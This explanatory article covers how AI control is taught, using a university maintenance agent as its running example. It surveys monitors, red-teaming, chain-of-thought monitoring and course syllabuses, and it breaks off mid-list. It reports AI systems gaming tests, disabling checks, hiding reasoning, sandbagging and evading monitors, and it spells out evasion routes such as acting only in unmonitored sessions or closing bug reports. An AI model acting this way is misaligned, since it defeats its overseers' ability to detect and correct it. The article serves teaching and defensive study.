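# Teaching AI control to students: what courses and workshops cover, how control schemes fail, and what students learn

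## What is AI control, and why is it taught to students?

AI control is the study of how to get useful work out of an AI agent that may have harmful aims, while limiting the damage it can do. Researchers in the field ask what would happen if a system had such aims, and whether the people in charge of it would notice in time. They do not claim that today's systems have them. Much of the method comes from computer security, especially work on dishonest employees. Universities, student groups and short training programmes have begun to teach AI control.

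### A university and its software agent

A university might put an AI agent in charge of maintaining its software. The agent reads bug reports, edits the registration system's code, runs tests and installs the new version overnight. Some bugs show up only in real data, so the university lets the agent read student records. For example, the agent has to open a student's transcript to find out why it shows the wrong grade.

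An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a computer, a browser or a code repository. Unlike earlier AI models, agents can act with direct effects on the systems they connect to, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its definition adds that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". For example, a chatbot that gets a grade wrong misleads the person who asked, while an agent that makes the same mistake can overwrite the transcript with the wrong grade.

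An agent is misaligned when it has aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend. A faulty agent is not necessarily misaligned. If the maintenance agent deletes a table of grades because it misread an instruction, it has made a mistake. If it disables the tests that its own code fails, because its training rewarded only passing tests, it has an aim the university never wanted. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and mistakes are more common. *Securing the future of AI agents*, by two senior staff at Google DeepMind (Shah and Flynn, 2026), describes a prototype that reviewed a million coding tasks by the company's agents. Most of what it flagged came from agents that had misread the task or were too eager to finish it. Mistakes and misalignment can each destroy a university's records, and many of the same safeguards (measures that prevent, detect or limit harmful actions)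 help with both.

The most common safeguard is a monitor, a person or AI model that reviews an agent's actions and raises an alarm when one looks harmful. At the university, this could be an administrator who reads the agent's log each morning, or a second AI model that checks every command before it runs. The morning review is inexpensive and doesn't slow the agent down, but the administrator would discover that records had been copied only after they had left the university. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for low-risk, reversible actions, such as a bad update on a test server, but want real-time blocking for the worst ones.

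If the monitor is itself an AI model, someone has to decide whether to trust it. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own agents, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) treat a model as trusted if it is incapable of dangerous adversarial reasoning. An untrusted model is capable of such reasoning, and nobody has strong assurance about its aims. Because trust depends on this lack of capability, the university's monitor will usually be less capable than the agent whose code it checks. Phuong and colleagues expect trusted monitoring to work only while that gap stays small. Once trusted models fall too far behind, developers might have to use an untrusted model to monitor copies of itself, and the countermeasures needed to prevent collusion do not exist yet.

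Researchers test these defenses by staging attacks. A blue team sets the agent's permissions and designs the monitor. A red team plays the attacker, for instance by instructing a copy of the agent to leak student records while it does its ordinary repairs. Researchers stage attacks because they have so little to observe otherwise. In mid-2026, Phuong and colleagues knew of no natural case of an AI system coherently pursuing the goals they guard against.

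### Alignment and control

Alignment is the work of giving an AI system the aims its developers intend. AI control is the work of limiting the harm a system can do even if alignment has failed and the system works against its safeguards. An aligned maintenance agent would not try to copy records. If a controlled agent did try, it could open only the record that the current bug concerns, a log would record every reading, and a monitor would check anything it sent out. The university can do little about alignment because it bought the agent from the company that trained it, but it can put most of the control measures in place itself.

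The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a journalist's account in Transformer of a conference on AI control. Bostrom started from an old problem in economics, which John Danaher illustrates with a house purchase in his summary of the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. A buyer with no time hires someone to view houses and negotiate, and then cannot tell how many houses that person really visited. The two have different interests, and the person hired knows more. In Bostrom's "control problem", humans hire a machine that may become cleverer than they are.

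He sorted the answers into two families. Motivation selection shapes what the machine wants, and corresponds to what people now call alignment. Capability control limits what it can do. (A newcomer who reads the book should know that Bostrom's "control problem" covers both families, whereas "AI control" today covers roughly the second.) Danaher's summary lists four kinds of capability control, and Bostrom had doubts about each:

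- Boxing cuts the machine off from the world, physically or by restricting the information that passes in and out. People still have to talk to it, and it can manipulate them.
- Stunting gives it slow hardware, little memory or narrow data. Too much of this and it is useless, too little and it finds a way round.
- Tripwires shut the project down when a detector notices an escape attempt, a sudden new ability or a suspicious change inside the system. The machine may get past them in a way nobody foresaw, and developers whose work keeps stopping may grow impatient with them.
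- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that good behaviour pays.

Bostrom's main example of an incentive shows that the two families are not cleanly separate. Suppose an AI system values nothing except certain secret number sequences, or tokens, which its owners hand over one at a time. The first gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it can ever have, the next gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Almost everything it can still gain comes from the next token, so a long-range plot that puts that token at risk is not worthwhile. In Bostrom's figures, the system will cooperate if it always sees at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it cheats and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates. But the scheme works only if the system already values the tokens, which is a fact about its aims. Danaher found the category confusing largely for this reason. Bostrom worried instead that the system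 might come to distrust the humans who hold the tokens and take precautions against them.

Present-day control research differs from the 2014 picture in two ways. First, Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human. Phuong and colleagues expect control to become infeasible against such a machine, and aim their plan at models around human level or moderately above it. Second, they give up on the sealed box. Agents, like employees, need deep access to do their jobs, and a maintenance agent that can't open any records can't repair a transcript. Rigid barriers alone are therefore not enough, and much of the protection has to come from noticing trouble and responding to it.

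A misaligned AI agent can be compared to a dishonest employee, which computer security calls an insider threat. Phuong and colleagues examine where the comparison holds and where it fails. Fewer than one in a thousand employees are insider threats, but if a company's agents are all copies of one misaligned model, nearly all of them could be. A rule that two parties must approve every export of student records protects very little if both are copies of that model. An employer also can't deter an agent with dismissal or prosecution. But unlike an employer monitoring staff, defenders can read an agent's chain of thought (the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts). They can also reset its memory and rerun a suspicious episode, or interrupt it all day without damaging morale.

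Most researchers treat alignment and control as complementary because each might help where the other is weak. Nobody can yet verify a trained model's aims, so it is reasonable to ask how to limit the harm if alignment fails, as Rohin Shah did when Kahn interviewed him for *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026). Control requires more resources as models improve and at some point stops working, but it can give researchers more time. Phuong and colleagues hope to use controlled models for alignment research, so that the models that eventually outgrow control are ones people can trust. Shah and Flynn compare the arrangement to a driving instructor with a second set of pedals, who trusts the learner but is still ready to brake. The analogy is a little too friendly, because control researchers plan for an agent that, unlike a learner driver, is looking for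 lapses in supervision.

The pessimistic assumption that a model is scheming (secretly working against its overseers) makes claims about safety easier to evaluate. MAIA's *Control & Scalable Oversight*, a session plan from a student group at MIT, asks students to be able to explain this advantage. A sincere agent and a deceptive one that is waiting for its chance can behave identically in every test, so good behaviour does not settle whether the university's agent means well. A red team can, however, test now whether an agent trying to steal records would be caught first, although the result is only as reliable as the red team is capable. *Transformer* raises the objection that taking control seriously means partly accepting that companies will deploy models whether or not they are aligned. People in the field disagree about how much that matters.

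### Why teaching has grown

Students are asking for courses in AI control, or at least in something close to it. In *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education*, published in October by the trade publication *Cybersecurity Dive*, Geller (2026) reported that student interest in AI safety was surging and that undergraduate classes, graduate classes and professional certificates were appearing across the United States. He linked this growth to recent incidents in which advanced AI models had hacked systems on their own. In a follow-up a month later, *Cybersecurity education in the AI era*, Geller (2026) described AI security as a popular new university discipline, though still less widespread than ordinary cybersecurity, and wrote that some colleges were "scrambling" to set up programmes.

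The numbers are firmer for cybersecurity, a neighbouring subject. The College Board, which runs college-level Advanced Placement courses for American high-school pupils, launched one in cybersecurity and projected 15,000 to 16,000 pupils for its first year. More than 20,000 enrolled, as Radcliffe reported in *Why 20,000 US students are turning to cybersecurity class as attacks mount* (2026). A College Board director told her that the country had over half a million openings in cybersecurity-related jobs. These figures do not measure demand for AI control. AI security also includes protecting AI systems from human hackers, and a pupil who signs up for a cybersecurity course may never have heard of a misaligned agent. Still, these pupils will arrive at university with some grounding in cybersecurity, which AI control borrows from. According to Geller, the established basics remain valuable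 because many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are old.

Students are also taught control because employers need people to build and run control systems. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that a significant part of the company's control plan was already in place, including work on access control and on monitoring chains of thought. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They use this to argue for stronger incentives and accountability, but it also supports training, because an organisation can only use these methods if someone there knows how to apply them.

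On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site *Axios*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that rapid advances in reasoning had made the models "difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests". Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills also attributed some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

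Her sources point to two causes, both relevant to what a course has to cover. First, developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at collecting the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing a safeguard. Second, the most advanced internal models have shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a cover story for readers. This concealment threatens the advantage over human insiders that Phuong and colleagues rely on most.

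The *Axios* report draws on an impressive number of sources, and the companies' replies do not contradict them. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Control research starts from the same premise, because the agents with the widest access to a company's systems are the ones working inside it. But the report relies on unnamed people's descriptions of tests, and "contain or control" could mean several things, from a model that broke out of a confined environment to one that merely ignored instructions. Casper and Mindermann, who wrote some months earlier and under their own names, broadly support the report, saying that behaviour that undermines control is now "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI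 systems operating outside anyone's control, with recovery extremely costly or impossible, and finds that experts differ widely on how likely it is.

The news makes the subject urgent for teachers, but it may also date the syllabus. One researcher told Mills that models that are cleverer than people will manage to trick them, and that many of the schemes used so far will then "go out the window". A course that taught a list of current safeguards would age badly, which is a reason to teach students how to examine a safeguard.

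### What a first course should leave a student able to do

A student should be able to state a threat model: what harm is feared, who or what could cause it, and with what access. One example is "The maintenance agent, which can read every student record and can send data over the internet, copies records to a computer outside the university." This is specific enough to suggest where to look, while "The AI might go rogue" is too vague to be a threat model. Phuong and colleagues group their threats under loss of control, sabotage of work and direct harm. At the university, examples of these would be the agent keeping itself running where no administrator can see it, delivering a security repair that doesn't work, and leaking the records. In a different threat model, an outsider hides instructions in a bug report. The agent's own aims may be good in that case, but the university needs a way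 to stop it from following an outsider's instructions.

The next step is to judge a safeguard against that threat. Shah and Flynn measure theirs by coverage (the share of activity that is monitored), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitor catches, also called the detection rate) and time to response. Suppose the university's monitor covers 80% of the agent's sessions and catches 90% of the harmful actions in them. It then catches 72% of all harmful actions, provided that they are spread evenly across sessions. If the agent could tell which sessions were unmonitored, it would save its harmful actions for those, and the monitor would catch none. Response time matters just as much. If the monitor sends an alert at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., the agent has seven hours to act before anyone can respond.

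Permissions need the same scrutiny. Flynn told Kahn that permissions tied to a role fit agents badly, because one agent may do work that belongs to many roles. Giving an agent all the access the human maintainer had may therefore give it more than a particular task requires. For example, it may need a transcript to trace a wrong grade, but it doesn't need one to fix the timetable.

The hardest thing to learn is to say what the evidence for a safeguard does not show. If a red team stages fifty thefts of student records and the monitor catches all fifty, the university knows how well the monitor detects thefts that this red team thought of, attempted by this version of the agent. It has learned little about how the monitor would handle a cleverer theft or the model that the vendor ships next spring. The results from Google DeepMind's million coding tasks have a similar limit. Most flagged events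 had innocent explanations, but that finding gives no information about events the monitor failed to flag.

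## Where is AI control taught, and how much of a course does it take?

AI control is usually taught as one topic in a broader course on AI safety, where it shares time with bias, economics, regulation and the training of models. Students can take such a course for university credit, in a reading group run by other students, online for free, or as a full-time programme lasting several weeks. Control rarely gets a week to itself in any of these settings, and some university courses have no lecture on it.

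### University courses

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is a graduate course on AI safety that Boaz Barak first taught in autumn 2025. It met weekly for thirteen sessions of two and three-quarter hours. Students needed to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, know the basics of machine learning, and be able to train a simple neural network in Python. The staff chose students from 274 people who had filled in an interest form, partly based on a trial assignment. Harvard (2025) counted 65 students in its official evaluation of the course, so roughly one in four got in.

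None of the thirteen lectures had "control" in its title. The closest was a session on 23 October about scheming, deception and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating). One of its two speakers was Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the organisation behind both of the control papers that MAIA, the MIT student group, assigns as core reading, so the Harvard students very likely heard about control that afternoon. But the session's seven readings were mostly about how models come to cheat, deceive or pursue the wrong goal, and did not include Redwood's control papers. An earlier lecture on security covered some ideas that control researchers also use, such as defence in depth (using several safeguards so that one may stop what another misses).

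Barak had many topics to fit into the course. His *Call for suggestions*, written before it began, listed eight ways AI could go wrong, including malfunction, bias, surveillance and arms races, with loss of control eighth. He also hoped to draw lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control, and to discuss policy.

He taught the course again in autumn 2026, and his blog, Windows on Theory (2026), has students' notes on the lectures. The first six lectures, up to 8 October, were an introduction, four sessions on cyber capabilities, the training of language models, recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) and economics, and a lecture by John Schulman on grading, reward hacking and alignment. Control is again missing from the titles, but the 2025 session on scheming came later in the term.

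UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) ran for a ten-week quarter, with two 80-minute classes in most weeks. None of its sixteen lecture classes was about control, and three were about watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text so that others can identify it. Students spent one class on AI agents and their risks, and another on jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model will read). They also discussed threat models when studying poisoned training data.

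*Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) describes a seven-week graduate course at a science and engineering university in Japan. It met once a week for three and a half hours, and 35 students enrolled in 2024. Because the students had mixed backgrounds, the instructors left out programming and had them plan evaluations and argue for safeguards instead. No session was about control. The closest were two invited talks, one partly about corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and one about the safety of agents.

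The same paper compares AI safety courses elsewhere, including those at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Tan and colleagues found that the university courses share a core of how models work, a set of safety concepts, and practice in evaluation. Among the safety concepts, they name robustness, adversarial vulnerabilities, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment, but not control. They call their comparison illustrative, and most of the syllabuses they read date from 2024, when Redwood's main papers on control had only just come out, so the comparison is weak evidence about courses today.

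Two newer courses look more promising from their descriptions. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026), a six-credit course for master's students, had a two-hour lecture and two hours of exercises on Mondays from April to July. Its three instructors said it would focus on language models and AI agents, but they did not list the lectures. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* (2026) covered the mathematics of AI safety in three hours of lectures a week for twelve weeks. It had places for 60 students, in person or online, and no formal prerequisites.

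### Student groups and the courses they copy

Student groups are more likely than university courses to list control by name in their schedules. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets weekly in small sections, each led by an experienced teaching assistant, with no work between meetings. Week 5 covers both control and scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Control is the last of the session's three parts and accounts for two of the four core texts.

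At TAISI, an eight-week student fellowship in Toronto, control is also taught in week 5, in a session that also covers robustness and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. *Robustness, Unlearning, and Control*, a session plan from another student-run programme, sets aside 30 minutes for a paper on unlearning and 20 for Redwood's control paper. That programme's opening session, *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, introduces the same week to students as "Robustness, unlearning", with no mention of control.

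TAISI's organisers describe their curriculum as almost a copy of one by BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses, and the other programme covers nearly the same topics in the same order. One decision at BlueDot Impact probably explains how much time both programmes spend on control, so they are poor evidence that separate groups of students each considered how much it deserves.

BlueDot Impact's current course for technical people, *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over either six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion with an expert. They need to know roughly how developers train a language model, which they can learn in a separate two-hour course. BlueDot says *Technical AI Safety* will cover five areas, including control, but none of the first four units has control as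 its title. Those units deal with the technical challenge, safer training, detecting danger and understanding how AI works. Unit 4 of BlueDot's AI strategy course includes an introduction to control as one of three core readings, and allows 40 minutes for all three.

### Full-time programmes

Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* course ran for five days in October 2025, with three hours of lectures on each of the first four mornings. One of its four topics covered both monitoring and interpretability. Oxford also has ARBOx, a two-week bootcamp that teaches a shortened version of the syllabus from ARENA, a longer programme in London.

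ARENA is a five-week course for people who want to work on technical AI safety. The first week is an optional refresher on neural networks. Interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and tends to do) then get a week each, and participants spend the last week on their own projects. Applicants take a coding test and an interview. ARENA received 571 applications for the course that began in May 2026, and 27 people started (ARENA, 2026).

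ARENA added control only recently. Its report on the previous course, which ran in January and February, listed threat modelling and building AI agents among the topics of the evaluations week, but not control (ARENA, 2026). By the summer, James Hindmarch, who leads the programme, had written new control material to supplement that week. So even in a programme for future specialists, control gets only part of a week, while interpretability and reinforcement learning each get a full week.

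### How much time control gets

| Course | Length | Size and entry | Place of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2025 | 13 meetings of 2¾ hours | 65 students, after 274 expressions of interest; machine learning, probability and Python | No lecture by name; one on scheming |
| UC San Diego, 2025 | 16 lecture classes of 80 minutes | University students, attending in person | No lecture by name; classes on agents and prompt injection |
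| Tan and colleagues, Japan, 2024 | 7 meetings of 3½ hours | 35 students; no programming | None; talks on corrigibility and agent safety |
| University of Tübingen, 2026 | 4 hours a week, April to July | Master's students; earlier machine learning courses helpful | No lecture list announced |
| Fields Institute, 2026 | 12 weeks of 3 hours | 60 places; no formal prerequisites | No week of its own; runtime monitoring in week 9 |
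| MAIA, 2026 | 8 weekly meetings | Small sections; no preparation | Last of three parts of week 5 |
| TAISI | 8 weeks | Student fellowship | Shares week 5 with robustness and unlearning |
| *Robustness, Unlearning, and Control* | 8 meetings of 2 hours | Student-run; no preparation | 20 minutes |
| BlueDot Impact | 30 hours | Online groups of about 8; basic knowledge of language models | One of five areas |
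| Oxford, 2025 | 5 days | University course | Monitoring shares a topic with interpretability |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | 5 weeks, full time | 27 starters from 571 applications; coding test and interview | Part of the evaluations week |

The student groups do give control only a fraction of one week, as is commonly thought. If the three parts of MAIA's session are equally long, control takes up about 4% of the eight weeks. Twenty minutes out of sixteen hours is about 2%.

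University courses are harder to judge because their titles can mislead. Week 6 at the Fields Institute mostly covers methods for reading and adjusting a model's internal activity, although its title, "Applications of interpretability to control and alignment", suggests more time on control than at any other university. These methods are closer to steering a model than to limiting the damage a misaligned one could do. Week 9, "Safety guarantees", has more useful material. It covers monitoring a system while it runs, and the difference between a statistical guarantee and one that holds in the worst case. That difference matters whenever a monitored agent can choose when to misbehave.

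If related lectures count, the university courses teach more AI control than the reading groups do. Harvard's course had a session on scheming and another on security, and San Diego's had classes on agents and on prompt injection. In Japan, a team could include a red-team plan in its final project. A first course on control should teach these skills, among others, and a student could learn several of them without hearing the term "AI control".

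Most of these courses lack control's starting assumption, that the agent itself may be misaligned. A lecture on prompt injection, for example, is usually about an outside attacker. Apart from the Harvard session with Shlegeris, none of the university lectures described in these outlines is clearly based on that assumption. So most of the university courses spend less time on control itself than "a fraction of one week" suggests, and more on the security and evaluation skills it relies on. All of them are broad surveys, though, and a research seminar could easily spend a whole term on control.

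### Who can attend, and who pays

A course for credit mostly serves students who are already enrolled, and often only those who have studied the necessary mathematics. Some courses can also be followed by people who aren't enrolled at the university. The Fields Institute lets people attend online, and charges nothing to students from its sponsoring and affiliated universities and 500 Canadian dollars to everyone else. Harvard publishes recordings of most lectures in Barak's course, so anyone can watch them, but viewers can't take part in the course.

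Reading groups have lower barriers, but they are still tied to a campus. At Columbia, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* cannot admit outsiders during term because of campus security. It opens to other New York students and to professionals only in the summer, when it meets remotely, and it expects some knowledge of machine learning. The Harvard student group's equivalent, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* (2026), runs every semester and every summer. The time commitment is small. At the University of California, Irvine, AI Safety UCI (2026) asks for up to two hours of reading and discussion a week. Students in Harvard's course, by comparison, reported about five and a half hours of work a week on top of the lectures.

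ARENA takes applications from anywhere, but it admits few ordinary students. It selects for technical skill and for the likelihood that someone will go on to work in AI safety. Of the 26 people who finished the summer 2026 course, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates, and only two were full-time undergraduate or master's students when they joined. Applications for that course closed on 8 March, and it began on 25 May. An undergraduate who becomes interested in control after the deadline would do better with BlueDot Impact, which is free and runs groups across many time zones.

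Computing is a separate expense that depends on what students do. Reading and discussion need none, which is one reason a student group can run on a budget for food. If students run an AI agent many times while a second model checks its actions, each run costs money. At Harvard, Barak reimbursed each group up to about $50 for a first project and $500 for the final one, and most groups used much less. If the 65 students had worked in groups of three and spent the full amount, the total would have been about $12,000. That is modest for Harvard, but a student group or a small college might struggle to pay it.

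Companies sometimes cover the cost of computing. Harvard's students received OpenAI credits, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave San Diego's students access to Tinker, its service for training models. Wang's course page states that the sponsor has no influence on grading, content or academic policies. ARENA is funded by grants and has a staff member who manages its computing.

### Who can teach it, and how quickly it dates

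Much of the expertise in control is outside universities. Harvard's 2025 syllabus names ten guest lecturers, of whom eight worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the other two for Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Barak is on the technical staff of OpenAI as well as the Harvard faculty, which he disclosed on the syllabus as a potential conflict of interest. This kind of conflict matters more for control than for most topics, because students of control have to ask whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough, and the people best able to answer often work for that company. Barak's course used models from several companies, and he wrote that he would count it a success if graduates went to work for OpenAI's competitors.

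Few universities could assemble that list. Without it, an instructor is likely to teach the parts of AI safety they already know, which may be why watermarking got three classes at San Diego. Student groups manage with less expertise because they follow a reading list. A well-prepared teaching assistant can lead a discussion of Redwood's paper without having done any control research, but will find it harder to answer a question about whether the paper's results would hold for a newer model or a different task. BlueDot Impact puts an expert in every discussion, which is useful mainly for questions like that. A single author wrote ARENA's new control material, which suggests that one knowledgeable person is enough to get started.

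That material then has to be kept up to date, and some settings manage this much better than others. One student wrote in Harvard's course evaluation that Barak assigned papers published that same week. His lecture list changes too. In September 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, spoke with a colleague about jailbreaks, prompt injection and other attacks on models. When Carlini came back in September 2026, he spoke about what models can do in cybersecurity.

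MAIA publishes a new curriculum for each cohort, but none of the dated readings for its control session is more recent than 2025. Its members can therefore finish the session without seeing Google DeepMind's control plan or anything else from 2026. Borrowing a syllabus saves a group months of work, but later improvements reach its students only if someone goes back to check the original. TAISI's curriculum, for example, follows an alignment course from BlueDot Impact, whose current technical course has a different set of units.

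## What does a first class on AI control explain?

MAIA's session at MIT has three parts, and in each one students assume something worse about the model than in the one before. They begin with work that people can't judge, which is a problem even when the model means no harm. Then they study the chain of thought, where a misbehaving model may still write down what it is doing. Finally, they assume the model is scheming and ask whether it could do serious damage. By the end, they should be able to compare ways of supervising difficult work, explain why reading the chain of thought is promising but fragile, distinguish control from alignment, and describe some control techniques and their limits.

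### Help for people who can't judge the work

Suppose the university's agent rewrites the code that calculates students' final averages. An administrator has to approve the change, but she doesn't know enough programming to check it. She looks at a few averages, finds them plausible and approves it. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because they train models partly on people's ratings, and a model can learn to produce whatever the raters approve of. BlueDot's introduction to the topic, one of the session's four core readings, gives the example of an AI system trained to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. The system learned to hover the hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it, without needing any intention to deceive them.

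One method of scalable oversight is to divide the task. Checking a summary of a whole book takes a long time, but anyone can check a summary of one page and then check a chapter summary against the page summaries. OpenAI used this approach in 2021. The university could check the rule for failed courses separately from the rule for repeated ones, but it might then miss a mistake in how the two rules combine. BlueDot found that little safety research still used the method directly by early 2024, because many tasks don't divide into simple parts.

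In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. One copy of the agent could defend the new code while another looks for a student whose average the code gets wrong. The administrator can't read the code, but she can work out that student's average by hand. However, the more persuasive side is not always right, and two copies of the same model might collude.

A third approach, weak-to-strong generalization, is to train a capable model on imperfect feedback and see what it learns. In one experiment, researchers train a large model on the answers of a much smaller one, mistakes included. The large model does much better than the smaller one, probably because it already had the knowledge and only needed to learn what the task was. If this held generally, people could train models more capable than themselves. But when OpenAI tried it in 2023, it worked quite well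 on some tasks and very poorly on others.

Control researchers can borrow these methods, but they have to adapt them to models that may be working together against the overseers. Even a very good reviewer is not enough if reviews are slow and expensive. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, another core reading, warns that such reviews may cover only some actions, while the harm may come from a few actions in a short period.

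### Reading the chain of thought

A language model produces text piece by piece. While it computes each piece, information moves through the network in only one direction, like parts on an assembly line, as Transformer put it. The model has to write down an intermediate result to use it again from the start of the network. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text at some point, and people can usually follow it because models learn to write from human language.

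*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), the session's core reading on the subject, distinguishes between a model needing to reason in writing and merely tending to. If the maintenance agent wanted to copy thousands of records unnoticed over several weeks, it would probably need to plan in writing. It could change a single grade with hardly any reasoning. A monitor might still catch the changed grade because models often write down more than they need to, but a model could stop doing so.

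There is good evidence that reading the text helps. Models have written "Let's hack" before cheating in tests, and one that followed instructions planted on a website wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the models if it had been running.

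Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile mainly because of how developers train and build models. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If developers instead penalise suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide its plans rather than abandon them. New designs might also let a model do more of its reasoning internally. Kahn describes one, the looped transformer, which passes information through the same part of the network several times without producing text. Studies have found that it can match a standard design with 50% to 90% less computing, so companies have a strong reason to adopt it.

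Some of this has since happened. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* was still reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks.

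OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but a model that was harder to catch would also receive fewer flags, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the flags depended on the chain of thought.

Experts disagree about how much of the problem comes from new designs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September that monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to design, and that the company had limited its use of looping. Two months later, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some design changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does better initial training.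 They expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute sees the same trend. Several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically to be easier to monitor improved monitoring, but it does not establish how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. The paper also separates three failures that a student could confuse. The agent's text may leave out the plan to copy records, it may contain the plan in a form nobody can follow, or it may state the plan clearly and the monitor may still miss it, which is the only one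 of the three that a better monitor would fix.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) adds that the text is useful only if a monitor that reads it catches more than a monitor that watches only actions. The university may not be able to check this itself, because developers have reasons to keep the full text private. For example, competitors could train their own models on it.

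### Suppose the agent wants to do harm

In the last part of the session, students stop asking what the agent is like and assume the worst. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that the maintenance agent wants to harm the university and will choose the best strategy available to it.
2. List the harm it could do with the access it has. It could copy student records, change grades, install a repair with a hidden weakness, or use the university's computers for work of its own.
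3. For each item, ask whether the safeguards would stop the agent, even if it was trying to get past them.
4. Measure how much harm the safeguards prevent, and how much useful work the university loses by using them.

The argument is useful even to people who don't believe its first step. The chance that the agent is misaligned and steals the records is the chance that it is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned agent gets past the safeguards. If those were 10% and 5%, the risk would be 0.5%. The university has no good way to estimate the first number, so it can assume 100%, which can't be too low, and work on reducing the second.

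Redwood Research counts safeguards as successful if they catch the agent before it does unacceptable harm, even if they don't make every attempt impossible. People would then know that they have a misaligned model and would be much more likely to shut it down. A university that stops the first attempted theft can suspend the agent, even if it didn't know the agent's aims beforehand.

The argument is easier to test than a claim about an agent's aims because it mostly concerns what the agent can do, which a red team can test without knowing those aims. A failed attack is reassuring only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the agent is. Redwood Research thought this was achievable for the first very useful models because a red team can think for longer, knows more about the safeguards, and can try again after a failure, whereas an agent that fails once may already have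 been caught.

One of those advantages has shrunk, because it is now less safe to assume that the agent can't plan in private. Redwood Research expected models to do little long reasoning outside their chain of thought, so a monitor would see most plans. But according to OpenAI's report, quoted by Davies and Bearman, the set of tasks that Astra can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A red team can still practise and learn from its mistakes.

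The argument also needs a good estimate of the agent's abilities, which is hard to get if the agent can hide them. A misaligned agent might fail a hacking test on purpose so that the university relaxes its safeguards. This worry is not just theoretical, because Astra can underperform unnoticed when told to. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests training a copy of the model to do the harmful task as well as it can, then testing the copy. Most universities could not do this themselves, though the developer could.

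If a test puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood Research guesses that the real chance is more like 5% to 20%, because the test may be flawed. This guess is a useful warning against taking a good test result at face value.

The list of harms can also be incomplete. Suppose staff learn about problems from bug reports, and nobody notices that the agent can close them. There will then be no safeguard against the agent hiding a problem this way, and no red team will test for it. Students can reduce the risk by identifying the worst use of each of the agent's permissions. They will still miss harms that come from combining several permissions, or from access that nobody knew the agent had.

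### Safeguards and what they cost

Most of the safeguards that students will meet in a first class belong to one of five kinds, which CSET's *AI Control*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, also covers:

- Limited permissions give the agent only the access that its task requires.
- A trusted model can review the agent's work and pass anything suspicious to a person.
- People can review the most consequential actions before they take effect.
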